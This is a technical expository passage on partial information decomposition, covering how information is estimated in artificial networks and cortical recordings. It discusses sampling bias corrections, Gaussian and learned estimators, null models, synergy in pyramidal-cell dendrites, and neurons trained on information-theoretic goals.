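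For a study of a single unit, choosing the measure to suit the question is often enough. BROJA suits the question of whether another unit could replace this one in any decision about the target. Shared exclusions are closer to the question of what two units have in common on each input. MMI is harder to justify by the question, except as a bound. A choice made after seeing the results has little value because the atoms can differ greatly between measures. Researchers who want only a summary of a whole layer can sometimes use measures that need no definition of redundancy.

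Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information and the length of the segment alongside any decomposition, so that readers can work out the range of every atom. The cautious end of the range depends on the claim. Someone who claims synergy should check that it remains at zero overlap, and someone who claims unique information should check that it remains at the MMI end. In one simulation, they drew random models in which each source contributes separately to the log-odds of a binary target, with no interaction term. The MMI decomposition contained synergy in 86% of these models, and in 46% there was no net synergy.

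They also propose a refinement for cases where redundancy and synergy cancel. It compares the data with the most random distribution that has the same pairwise relations. The difference in co-information between the two is the synergy that requires all three variables at once, and a standard statistical test can check whether it is zero. This difference is 1 bit in the example that combines a shared flip with an XOR, and zero in the AND gate, where the pairwise relations determine the full distribution.

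We can also bound the unique information of one unit among many. In any nonnegative decomposition, it can't exceed the information the unit carries about the target alone, or the amount the unit adds to any set of the other units. It is at least the unit's own information minus that of all the other units combined, or zero if that difference is negative. In a layer with hundreds of units, the others together usually carry more information about the target than any single unit does, so the lower bound is zero. Without choosing a measure, we can then show that a unit has little unique information, but not that it has any.

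The same bound explains a result that could be mistaken for a finding about psychiatric symptoms. A study cited by Van Santen and colleagues merged all the other symptoms into one context variable, decomposed the information with MMI, and found unique information at or near zero for every connection between symptoms. MMI gives a single symptom exactly zero unique information whenever the context carries at least as much information about the target as that symptom does.

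## Estimating information in artificial networks and in cortical recordings

The gates and codes in the earlier examples had known probabilities. For a trained network or a brain, researchers must estimate the probabilities from recorded activity, and the estimates can be misleading whichever redundancy measure they choose. In a network without noise, the exact mutual information between a layer and its input usually stays the same however much training changes the layer. In a brain recording with few samples, unrelated variables appear to carry information about each other, and a decomposition counts most of this false information as synergy.

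### The information plane

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tried to follow a network's learning by plotting each layer as a point in a plane. The coordinates are $I(X;L)$, the information that the layer's activations $L$ carry about the input $X$, and $I(L;Y)$, the information they carry about the correct label $Y$. The network had 12 binary inputs, and therefore 4,096 possible input patterns, and its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each neuron used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each activation fell into for every input, and computed both coordinates from the bins.

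The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss "compression" and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks. They treated each layer as one variable, because an invertible transformation of a layer leaves its information about the input and the label unchanged even if the individual neurons then encode entirely different features. They called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless".

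Saxe and colleagues objected that the compression came from tanh neurons saturating (getting stuck near −1 or 1). They did not see compression with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later results were mixed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) found both phases in a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers and reduced each layer's output to four numbers before estimating information. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

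### Why the exact value doesn't change

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) why the binned curves could not have been tracking mutual information. The 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 12 bits. Tanh is strictly increasing, so two inputs produce the same activation only if their weighted sums are exactly equal, which happens only for special values of the weights. For almost all weights, every input has its own activation. The exact activation therefore identifies the input, and $I(X;L)$ is 12 bits before, during and after training. A footnote in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) points out that this is true "even if T consists of a single neuron", where T is the layer. If the input is continuous, the activation can carry an unlimited number of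 the input's digits, and the mutual information is infinite.

Measuring information about the label instead of the input doesn't help, because an activation that identifies the input also identifies everything the input determines. The information about the label is therefore constant too.

Binning does give a number that changes, but a noise-free network has no uncertainty about the bin once the input is known:

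$$I(X;\mathrm{Bin}(L)) = H(\mathrm{Bin}(L)) - H(\mathrm{Bin}(L)|X) = H(\mathrm{Bin}(L))$$

The same holds for any noise-free unit with discrete values, whose information about its complete input is its entropy. In a PID with the complete input as the target, the co-information of two such units is the mutual information between their activations. BROJA, the measure based on decisions, then gives no synergy, a redundancy equal to that mutual information, and unique information equal to each unit's remaining entropy. We could compute all four atoms from the activations alone.

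Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the binned entropy measures clustering. The entropy is high when the activations are spread over many bins, and it falls when training pushes them together into a few. The bin width determines how tight a cluster must be to lower the entropy, and with narrow enough bins the entropy curves rise to 12 bits and stay there.

Measuring units individually can reveal clustering that is hidden when the whole layer is measured at once. In a network for handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, but the entropy of each layer stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. The layers had so many neurons that hardly any two images shared the same pattern of bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned each unit of the third layer separately, the entropy of most units fell over 128 rounds of training.

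### Adding noise, quantizing, or limiting the decoder

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that this noise is part of the network itself, whereas the earlier studies used binning or noise only in the measurement. The later layers receive the noisy values, so they also lose any difference between inputs that the noise hides.

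Their smallest example is one tanh neuron that learns to separate four possible inputs into {−3, −1, 1} and {3}. As the weight grows, the four outputs first move apart, and then the three from the same class merge near −1, one after another. If all four outputs are clearly distinguishable, the neuron carries 2 bits about the input. This falls to 1.5 bits after two outputs merge and to 0.811 bits after the third joins them. With more noise, the three outputs are never distinguishable from one another, and the information only rises as the two classes separate. So whether this neuron "compresses" depends on the noise level.

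Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with tanh activations. The compression disappeared when they constrained the weights to keep most neurons from saturating, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test loss was rising late in training while two layers were still compressing. This is evidence against the idea that compression explains good performance on new data, though it comes from one small task.

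The noise has to be small enough not to change the network's behaviour. The digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. When the noise is small, the estimate needs many samples. In one case the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, but Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

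Another option is to give the activations only a few possible values. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, quantized activations during both training and analysis, so the network itself computes with the discrete values. Different inputs can then produce the same activation, so a layer can lose information about the label, and researchers can compute how much remains. A unit's information about the complete input still equals its entropy, because quantization adds no noise.

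Another approach is to restrict the observer instead of changing the network. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues mention definitions of "usable" information, which count only what a limited kind of decoder can extract, and the older practice of training linear probes. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. For example, a linear decoder can extract no information about the XOR of two coin flips from the flips themselves, but it can extract the whole bit from a later unit that has computed the XOR.

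| Method | What it measures | What the result depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binning after training | how far the activations cluster | bin width |
| Noise in the network | how well inputs can be told apart from noisy activations | noise level |
| Quantization during training | exact information in a low-precision network | number of levels |
| Limited decoder | what one kind of decoder can extract | the kind of decoder |

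Of these options, only the limited decoder leaves the original network unchanged and does not reduce to counting clusters when applied to a single unit. But it needs a target variable to decode, so the problem of missing labels remains.

### How limited data creates information

Neurons in the brain are noisy, so their information about a stimulus is neither constant nor infinite, but it is hard to estimate from a limited number of trials. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, puts observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. Even if a neuron has the same response probabilities for two stimuli, its observed responses will differ a little by chance, and the plug-in estimate counts this difference as information.

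We can calculate the average error. Suppose a variable has $K$ possible values and we observe it $N$ times. The observed frequency of a value with probability $p$ scatters around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/N$. Each value contributes $-p\log_2 p$ to the entropy, and this function curves downward, so scatter lowers its average. Its second derivative is $-1/(p\ln 2)$, and the leading term of the error is

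$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{p\ln 2}\right)\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = -\frac{1-p}{2N\ln 2}$$

Adding this up over all $K$ values gives $-(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$. The plug-in entropy is too low by that amount.

Mutual information is $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. The joint variable has up to $|X||Y|$ values, so its entropy has the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign. The errors combine to

$$\frac{(|X||Y|-1)-(|X|-1)-(|Y|-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

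The plug-in estimate of information is therefore too high on average. The numerator is the number of free parameters in the relation between $X$ and $Y$, and each one adds about 0.72/$N$ bits of bias.

Suppose two independent units have eight activation levels each, and neither has anything to do with a target that has ten classes. With 1,000 samples, the error for one unit is 7 × 9 / (2,000 × 0.693) = 0.045 bits. The pair has 64 combined levels, so its error is 63 × 9 / (2,000 × 0.693) = 0.409 bits. The difference between the joint information and the sum of the single ones is 0.409 − 2 × 0.045, or about 0.32 bits of spurious net synergy. Decomposing the joint information with MMI gives roughly 0.04 bits of redundancy and 0.36 bits of synergy, when both should be zero.

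The formula is only a first approximation, and here it underestimates the bias because the 1,000 samples are spread over 640 combinations of class and levels, fewer than two for each. If all combinations are equally likely, the estimated joint information is actually about 0.48 bits too high.

### Corrections tested on spiking neurons

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) examines how sampling bias affects each atom. With $R$ levels per source, $S$ target values and $N$ samples, the error in synergy grows as $SR^2/N$ and the error in redundancy at most as $SR/N$. This is because synergy depends on the joint distribution of both sources and the target, whereas redundancy, under the measures tested (BROJA, $I_{min}$ and MMI), depends only on each source's own relation to the target. Using more levels therefore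 makes a layer or a brain area look more synergistic.

They tested several corrections on simulated neurons whose true atoms they knew. Quadratic extrapolation recomputes the decomposition on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve in $1/N$ and $1/N^2$ to the results, and reads off the value for unlimited data. Shuffle subtraction randomly reassigns the target values to the trials, which destroys all real information, and subtracts whatever information still appears. Extrapolation tended to leave synergy slightly too high, while shuffling tended to leave it slightly too low because the error is larger in data without any information than in data with some. They recommend a weighted average of the two corrections.

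As a rule of thumb, these corrections work well when $N$ exceeds $4SR^2$. The example with eight levels and ten classes would need more than 2,560 samples. Without a correction, the estimate of joint information from 2,560 samples would still be about 0.16 bits too high.

Lorenz and colleagues then reanalyzed three recordings of spiking neurons. In each, the sources were two neurons recorded at the same time and the target was a property of the animal's surroundings. The last column gives the false synergy as a percentage of the synergy that remained after correction.

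| Recording | Neuron pairs | Target | Levels per neuron | Samples (average) | False synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 6,209 | low or high tone | 3 | 140 | about 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 36,158 | 12 positions on a track | 2 | 870 | about 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 83 | 399 natural sounds | 2 | 43,092 | about 800% |

The monkey recording has by far the most samples but the worst distortion, because its target has 399 values and the real synergy is tiny. The first-order formula gives a false net synergy of only about 0.007 bits for this recording. In both recordings from auditory cortex, estimated synergy was higher than redundancy before correction and lower afterward, while redundancy hardly changed. Some synergy remained in all three recordings even after shuffle subtraction, the more conservative correction. The corrected results were nearly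 the same when Lorenz and colleagues used only half the data.

These decompositions are small, with two neurons at a time and two or three levels per neuron. Using so few levels keeps the error manageable but discards any information in the finer differences between spike counts.

### Gaussian estimates and the mouse visual cortex

Binning is impractical for whole populations, since even ten neurons with three levels each have 59,049 combined states. A common alternative is to assume that all the variables together follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes every information quantity a function of their covariances. For a single-number target, the information is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2$ of the ratio of the target's variance to the variance that remains once the source is known.

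Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, developed a Gaussian version of BROJA and applied it to their recordings from more than 80 mice, made with six probes in the visual cortex while the mice did a visual task. The mice saw natural images in flashes of 250 milliseconds, and the same image repeated a variable number of times before it changed. A mouse received water if it licked when the image changed.

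Venkatesh and colleagues used activity in the primary visual cortex as the target and activity in two higher visual areas as the sources. They reduced each area's activity in every 50-millisecond window to its ten strongest joint patterns (principal components). Across 40 mice, the two higher areas carried more redundant information about the primary area when the image had changed than when it had repeated, and the redundancy lasted slightly longer. The difference remained when they divided redundancy by the total information. They concluded that the visual cortex passes information on more robustly when that information matters for behaviour.

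The decomposition used only brain activity, with no stimulus as the target. The experimenters' labels served only to sort the flashes into changes and repeats. However, each source was a mixture of many neurons, so the result does not show what any single neuron encodes.

Venkatesh and colleagues were the first to correct a PID for limited data. They assumed that limited data inflates the union information (redundancy plus both unique parts) by the same percentage as the joint information. Lorenz and colleagues found that the union is inflated much less, so the correction subtracts too much from it and leaves both redundancy and synergy too high. In their simulations, the remaining error could reach 30–40% of the true joint information. This error affects the reliability of the absolute values for the mice more than that of the comparison between flashes. The comparison is safest with equal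 numbers of changes and repeats, since the error grows with fewer samples.

The Gaussian BROJA decomposition used to require a slow numerical search. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replaced the search with a formula. Let $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ be the covariance matrices of the target that remain after observing source 1 and source 2. Solving $\Gamma_2 v = \lambda\,\Gamma_1 v$ gives one number $\lambda_i$ for each dimension of the target, and

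$$\mathrm{Unq}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(\log_2\lambda_i,\,0), \qquad \mathrm{Unq}_2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(-\log_2\lambda_i,\,0)$$

Each $\lambda_i$ compares how much uncertainty the two sources leave in one direction of the target, and the source that leaves less has the unique information for that direction. For example, let the target be two independent numbers with variance 1. Source 1 leaves variances of 1/5 and 1/2, and source 2 leaves 1/2 and 1/3. Then the $\lambda_i$ are 2.5 and 2/3. Source 1 has ½ log₂ 2.5 = 0.66 bits of unique information, all about the first number, and source 2 has ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.29 bits, all about the second.

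If the target is a single number, there is only one $\lambda$, so at least one source must have zero unique information. Barrett showed in 2015 that Gaussian BROJA is identical to MMI in this case. So a Gaussian analysis with one unit's activation as the target gives the weaker source no unique information, whatever the data.

A Gaussian estimate also misses any relation that leaves the covariances unchanged. Two coin flips and their XOR have no pairwise covariance, so the estimate gives zero bits instead of the correct one bit of synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues found that Gaussian estimates agreed well with the exact decomposition for simulated Poisson spike counts, using a million samples. But Lorenz and colleagues got extremely low information values from the Gaussian method in two of three real spiking recordings, and they recommend discrete estimates for spikes. The activations of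 a unit that is silent on most text and active on JavaScript are distributed more like spike counts than like a Gaussian.

### Nearest neighbours, learned distributions and flows

Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume a particular shape for the data's distribution. They estimate the density of the data around each sample from the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, assuming that the density is nearly constant within that distance. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024) used this approach to estimate the shared-exclusions measure in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*.

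That measure depends on the probability that source 1 *or* source 2 has its observed value. For continuous variables, both probabilities shrink to zero, and the result depends on how fast each one shrinks. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues add the two densities, but a density depends on the unit of measurement. Recording one of two heights in feet instead of centimetres would change the redundancy but none of the mutual informations. They suggest rescaling such variables first, unless they come from equivalent sources. Neurons in the same layer may count as equivalent. A neuron and an attention head probably don't, in which case the researcher's choice of scale becomes part of the definition of redundancy.

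Learned estimators use a neural network trained to represent the distributions that a decomposition needs. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted one such estimator of BROJA to 26 models that answer questions about images. The sources were the averaged internal vectors for the image and for the text. The target was the model's own choice among a few given answers, so the analysis needed no correct answers. On two of four question sets, synergy made up a clearly larger share of the information. On the other two, which test medical knowledge and whether models hallucinate relations, more of the information was unique to the text.

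The estimator requires a target with a finite number of values, which is why Xiu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. It also requires the model's prediction from the image alone, which they approximated by replacing the text with random noise and running the model again. The mutual information in the PID equations refers to the model's average answer to an image over the texts that could accompany it, which is not the same as its answer to the image with noise. The atoms therefore depend partly on how the model reacts to meaningless input.

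The search for BROJA's reference distribution can also stop too early, as the routine in the dit package did. The estimate of unique information is then too high, and the estimates of redundancy and synergy are too low.

Flow-based estimators combine learning with the Gaussian shortcut. According to Sheelo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train invertible networks, called normalizing flows, to transform the variables until each source and the target look jointly Gaussian, and then apply the Gaussian decomposition. Invertible transformations of each variable preserve mutual information, so no information is lost if the training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues also proved that when each source is jointly Gaussian with the target, a Gaussian distribution solves BROJA's minimization exactly, as Venkatesh and colleagues had conjectured. The method still assumes that the flows can make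 real data Gaussian enough, which is hard to guarantee for units that are exactly zero most of the time.

### Shuffled data and other null models

A null model is a version of the data without the effect being tested. If the analysis still finds the effect there, the analysis itself produced it.

Sheelo and colleagues used brain scans of eight people who had each seen about 9,000 images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area in the left hemisphere. The uncorrected joint information averaged 242 bits. After they shuffled the target across images, it was still 127 bits, with synergy as the largest part. This is roughly what the parameter count predicts. A Gaussian model has one free parameter for each pairing of a source dimension with a target dimension, and at 0.72/$N$ bits each, the average error would be about 105 bits to first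 order.

With a correction adapted from Lorenz and colleagues, the joint information in the real data fell to 115 bits and the synergy fell from 73 bits to 24. In the shuffled data, every atom ended up within about one bit of zero. That is reassuring, but shuffled data are an easy test, because the correction itself relies partly on shuffling and because shuffled data, unlike the real data, contain no information. By the rule of thumb for Gaussian estimates, which is four samples per dimension of the sources and target combined, these scans would need more than 11,000 images per person. Sheelo and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of speed. It took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for the previous method.

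Activity recorded before a stimulus appears can also serve as a null model, because it cannot contain information about the stimulus. Lorenz and colleagues analyzed magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG) from 30 people, with three visual areas as sources and the position of a visual stimulus as the target. Before the stimulus appeared, the uncorrected estimates still showed information and synergy, which the corrections removed. After it appeared, the uncorrected estimates again suggested more synergy than redundancy, but neither was statistically significant after correction.

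Shuffling the target tests whether the sources carry any information about it, but not whether synergy comes from an interaction between the sources. To test that, we can shuffle one source among trials with the same target value. Each source keeps its own relation to the target, so redundancy and unique information do not change under BROJA, $I_{min}$ and MMI, and only synergy can change. In the AND gate, this shuffle would lower the joint information from 0.811 to 0.541 bits and BROJA's synergy from 0.500 to 0.230 bits. Almost half of the synergy is therefore present even when the inputs vary independently for each output.

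The number and type of shuffles also matter. Lorenz and colleagues used 20 shuffles, which is enough to estimate an average error. In a significance test, however, the lowest p-value 20 shuffles can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. If samples resemble their neighbours, as successive moments in a scan or successive words in a text do, a complete shuffle also destroys that resemblance and makes the null model too easy to exceed. Shifting the whole sequence by a random amount preserves most of the resemblance.

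When the target is the complete input to a noise-free network and every text or image in the sample is different, each input occurs with exactly one activation, both before and after shuffling. The plug-in information therefore equals the unit's entropy in both cases, and shuffle subtraction leaves zero. To get any other result, the inputs must have something in common, such as a label, a feature, or membership in a group of similar inputs.

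## Decomposing a single neuron's output among its inputs

In a noise-free network, a unit's information about its complete input equals the entropy of its output. We can learn more by treating the unit's output as the target and the signals it receives as the sources. The decomposition then describes how those signals combine to produce the output. This requires recordings of the inputs and the output but no labels.

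### The five parts of a neuron's entropy

Let $Y$ be the neuron's output and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two groups of its inputs. The entropy of the output splits into five parts:

$$H(Y) = \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn} + H(Y|S_1,S_2)$$

The last term, the residual entropy, is the variation that neither source explains. It can come from noise inside the neuron or from unrecorded inputs.

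Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, each active half the time. It fires half the time when both are active and never otherwise, so it fires one-eighth of the time and its output has an entropy of 0.544 bits. When both inputs are active, 1 bit of uncertainty about the output remains. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits. The inputs explain the other 0.294 bits. Under BROJA, 0.138 of these are redundant and 0.156 synergistic, and neither input has unique information.

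*Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* (2022) explains that in neuroscience the sources are usually the individual neurons that send signals to the target neuron. More than a few sources produce too many atoms to compute, so researchers merge the inputs into two or three classes.

The result depends on how the inputs are grouped into classes. Take a unit that computes the XOR of inputs $a$ and $b$ and ignores a third input, $c$. If one class is $a$ and the other is $b$ and $c$, the unit's bit is synergistic. If one class is $a$ and $b$ and the other is $c$, the same bit is unique to the first class. The method is therefore most convincing for neurons whose inputs fall into classes independently of the analysis.

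### Two kinds of input to a pyramidal cell

Layer 5 pyramidal cells, which are large neurons in a deep layer of the cortex, have two such classes. Their basal dendrites, the branches near the cell body, receive signals about the outside world from lower areas of the cortex. Their apical dendrite extends far from the cell body and ends in a tuft of branches that receive signals about the context from higher areas. According to one hypothesis, called apical amplification, apical input strengthens the cell's response to basal input but does little to drive the cell by itself. If this is right, we would expect a PID to show a lot of unique basal information, little unique apical information, and considerable synergy.

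Schulz, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *GABAB Receptor-Mediated Regulation of Dendro-Somatic Synergy in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, tested this on 16 cells in slices of rat cortex. They injected current through one electrode at the cell body, as a substitute for basal input, and another at the apical dendrite. The currents were modelled on a living rat's responses to hind limb stimulation, and each cell received 25 to 49 combinations of strengths. They then divided the recordings into 120-millisecond windows, sorted each current into four levels, and noted whether the cell fired zero, one, or at least two spikes.

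Together, the two currents carried an average of 0.80 bits of information about the spike count. With BROJA and a correction for sampling bias, 49.0% of this information was unique to the cell body, 3.7% was unique to the apical dendrite, 35.6% was synergistic, and the remaining 12% or so was redundant.

Schulz and colleagues then repeated the measurements while puffing baclofen onto the apical dendrite to activate inhibitory receptors there. The share unique to the cell body rose to 73.4%, and synergy fell by about half. Each cell received the same combinations of currents in both conditions, so different inputs cannot explain the change.

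Further experiments linked the synergy to a physical mechanism. Dendritic current reached the cell body more effectively when the voltage in the dendrite was more positive, and this effectiveness doubled with every 28.7 millivolts. Baclofen weakens this effect by opening potassium channels that let current leak out. When Schulz and colleagues blocked these channels with another drug, baclofen no longer reduced synergy significantly, although they tested only five cells this way.

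Schulz and colleagues also blocked the calcium channels that produce rapid bursts of spikes, which many researchers had considered the main cause of apical amplification. The share of intervals between spikes that were shorter than 15 milliseconds fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but no atom changed noticeably. This doesn't rule out a role for bursts, because the analysis counted bursts of two and five spikes alike as "at least two" and ignored when spikes occurred within the 120-millisecond window. They expect calcium channels to contribute to synergy on a finer time scale.

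### Five decompositions of the same cells

Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, reanalyzed 15 of these cells with five measures: BROJA, $I_{dep}$, shared exclusions, $I_{ccs}$ and $I_{pm}$. The last two also score each observation separately and can give negative atoms. The table shows the median of each atom as a percentage of the joint information, first without baclofen and then with it.

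| Measure | Unique, basal | Unique, apical | Redundant | Synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BROJA | 49.7 → 74.5 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 11.9 → 5.0 | 38.6 → 21.1 |
| $I_{dep}$ | 51.9 → 74.6 | 10.3 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 2.7 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| $I_{ccs}$ | 47.7 → 70.0 | 6.7 → −0.1 | 7.4 → 4.7 | 34.3 → 23.2 |
| $I_{pm}$ | −27.8 → −12.7 | −67.8 → −81.7 | 86.6 → 88.4 | 112.4 → 106.3 |
| Shared exclusions | 18.5 → 19.2 | −24.2 → −22.2 | 38.3 → 42.9 | 65.1 → 58.7 |

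The first three measures give similar results, but the other two differ greatly from them and from each other. Under $I_{pm}$, synergy is larger than all the information the two inputs carry together, which Kay and colleagues consider nonsensical.

The measures agree better about the effect of baclofen. Synergy fell significantly under all five. Redundancy fell significantly under BROJA, $I_{dep}$ and $I_{ccs}$, rose significantly under shared exclusions, and did not change significantly under $I_{pm}$.

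The synergy result is robust because ordinary mutual information fixes the net synergy (synergy minus redundancy), which fell by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points in a typical cell. BROJA splits this change into a large fall in synergy and a smaller fall in redundancy, while shared exclusions split it into a small fall in synergy and a small rise in redundancy.

In any nonnegative decomposition, synergy is at least the net synergy and at most the information that apical input adds when basal input is already known. Kay and colleagues report medians of 26.9% and 38.8% for these two bounds without baclofen, and 13.6% and 22.4% with it. These ranges don't overlap, so median synergy was lower with baclofen under every nonnegative decomposition.

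The evidence that apical input has almost no unique information is weaker. Apical input alone carried a median of 16.3% of the joint information without baclofen, and a nonnegative decomposition could count none, some or all of that as unique. BROJA gives 0.7% and $I_{dep}$ gives 10.3%. BROJA tends to assign little unique information to the weaker source, which in these cells is apical input.

Kay and colleagues recommend BROJA, $I_{dep}$ and $I_{ccs}$ for data like these because the three agree with one another and with what physiologists expect of pyramidal cells. They acknowledge that nobody can know the true size of the atoms. Agreement with expectations is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but its results can't then count as independent support for those expectations.

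### A simulated cell and the range of its inputs

Kay and colleagues also analyzed a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell. They varied the number of active basal inputs from 0 to 300 and the number of active apical inputs from 0 to 200, both in steps of 10, and gave all 651 combinations equal probability. They sorted the output into three categories. The inputs completely determined the category, so there was no residual entropy, and the output's entire 1.54 bits of entropy were divided among the four atoms.

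At least 41% of this information was synergistic under any nonnegative measure. The BROJA measure gave 37.7% as unique to basal input and none as unique to apical input. The shared-exclusions measure gave 17.4% as unique to basal input and −20.3% as unique to apical input. The basal figure is 37.7 points higher than the apical figure under both measures, as the equations of partial information decomposition (PID) require.

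When Kay and colleagues restricted the number of basal inputs to the range from 0 to 140, apical input had more unique information than basal input. With a range of 0 to 150 or more, basal input had more. In this model, basal inputs can't trigger a spike on their own until about 150 of them are active, so whether basal input drives the cell depends on the input conditions. This affects real cells too, because experimenters choose the currents in a slice. A living brain may supply other combinations, which would give the same cell different atoms.

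### Neurons trained on a chosen mix of atoms

We can also train a neuron to have the atoms we choose, instead of measuring those of an existing neuron. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) calls such a neuron infomorphic. Like a pyramidal cell, it has two classes of input. It adds up its receptive inputs, with adjustable weights, into a number $r$ and its contextual inputs into a number $c$. Its output is +1 or −1, with a probability that depends on $r$ and $c$.

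The neuron adjusts its weights to maximize a goal function, which is a weighted sum of the five parts of its output entropy:

$$G = \Gamma_{1}\mathrm{Unq}_R + \Gamma_{2}\mathrm{Unq}_C + \Gamma_{3}\mathrm{Red} + \Gamma_{4}\mathrm{Syn} + \Gamma_{5}H(Y|R,C)$$

The designer sets the five coefficients $\Gamma$. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the neuron, sorts its values of $r$ and $c$ into bins, estimates the atoms from the resulting frequencies, and changes the neuron's weights in the direction that increases $G$. This weight update requires a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so Makkeh and colleagues use shared exclusions.

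In the first of three tasks, ten neurons learned to classify handwritten digits. Each neuron received the whole image as its receptive input and a signal indicating whether one particular digit was present as its contextual input. The goal was mainly redundancy, so that the output would contain the information shared by the image and the label. Small coefficients of 0.1 on the other three atoms kept neurons from settling on a constant output.

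The probability of firing depended on $r(0.5 + \sigma(2rc))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The label could scale $r$ by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 but could not reverse its sign. The test had no label, so the factor was 1. The average accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Without the label, each neuron computes the same function as logistic regression, so it could not have done better. The experiment uses labels as a source instead of the target.

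In the second task, which had no labels, eight neurons received images of 8 × 8 pixels containing up to eight horizontal bars, each present half the time and independently of the others. Each neuron's contextual input was the output of the other seven, and its goal $G$ was the unique information of its receptive input. A neuron could increase $G$ only by encoding information about the image that the others did not. In almost all cases the neurons learned to encode different bars, and together they carried close to the full 8 bits of information about the image. The average unique information was 0.77 bits per neuron. When two neurons encoded the same bar, both had low unique information and high redundancy, so the error could be detected from the atoms without inspecting the images.

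But the atoms don't show which bar a neuron encodes. If two neurons swapped bars, their atoms would stay the same. To identify the bar, Makkeh and colleagues plotted each neuron's receptive weights as an image, which is possible because each weight belongs to a known pixel.

The third task tested memory in a network of 100 neurons. Each neuron received one element of a pattern as its receptive input and the outputs of the other 99 as its contextual input, and redundancy was again the main goal. The network could store 35 patterns, compared with 14 for a classical Hopfield network of the same size.

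Two classes of input are not enough for harder classification tasks, because many neurons end up encoding the same thing if every neuron maximizes the redundancy between the image and the complete label. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, added a third class, the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. One of the resulting 18 atoms is the information available from the image and also from the label, but not from the other neurons. Maximizing this atom pushes each neuron to encode information about the label that the rest of the layer does not. With goals of this kind, networks with one hidden layer classified digits about as well as networks trained by backpropagation, the usual method, which adjusts all the weights to reduce a single overall error.

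Schneider and colleagues sorted each of the three inputs into 20 levels. With 8,000 combinations for each batch to cover, their estimates of the atoms may be far from the true values. Good performance doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, or that shared exclusions are the right definition of redundancy. Matthias and colleagues similarly take the success of infomorphic networks as evidence that PID quantities work as learning goals, even if people dispute whether those quantities measure unique, redundant or synergistic information.

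### Redundancy in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its neurons. Given a damaged version of a pattern, it updates its neurons repeatedly until, if recall succeeds, they match the complete pattern. Its memory load is the number of stored patterns divided by the number of neurons. With the classical rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that have the same value in a pattern, recall breaks down above a load of about 0.14.

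*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* first decomposes the output of neurons trained with this rule. The two sources are the signal from the other neurons, $R$, and the correct pattern element, $T$, which has no influence on the output here. Nearly all the information is redundant below a load of 0.14. Above that load, redundancy falls and the information unique to $R$ rises. The preprint's appendix reports the same result with four other measures.

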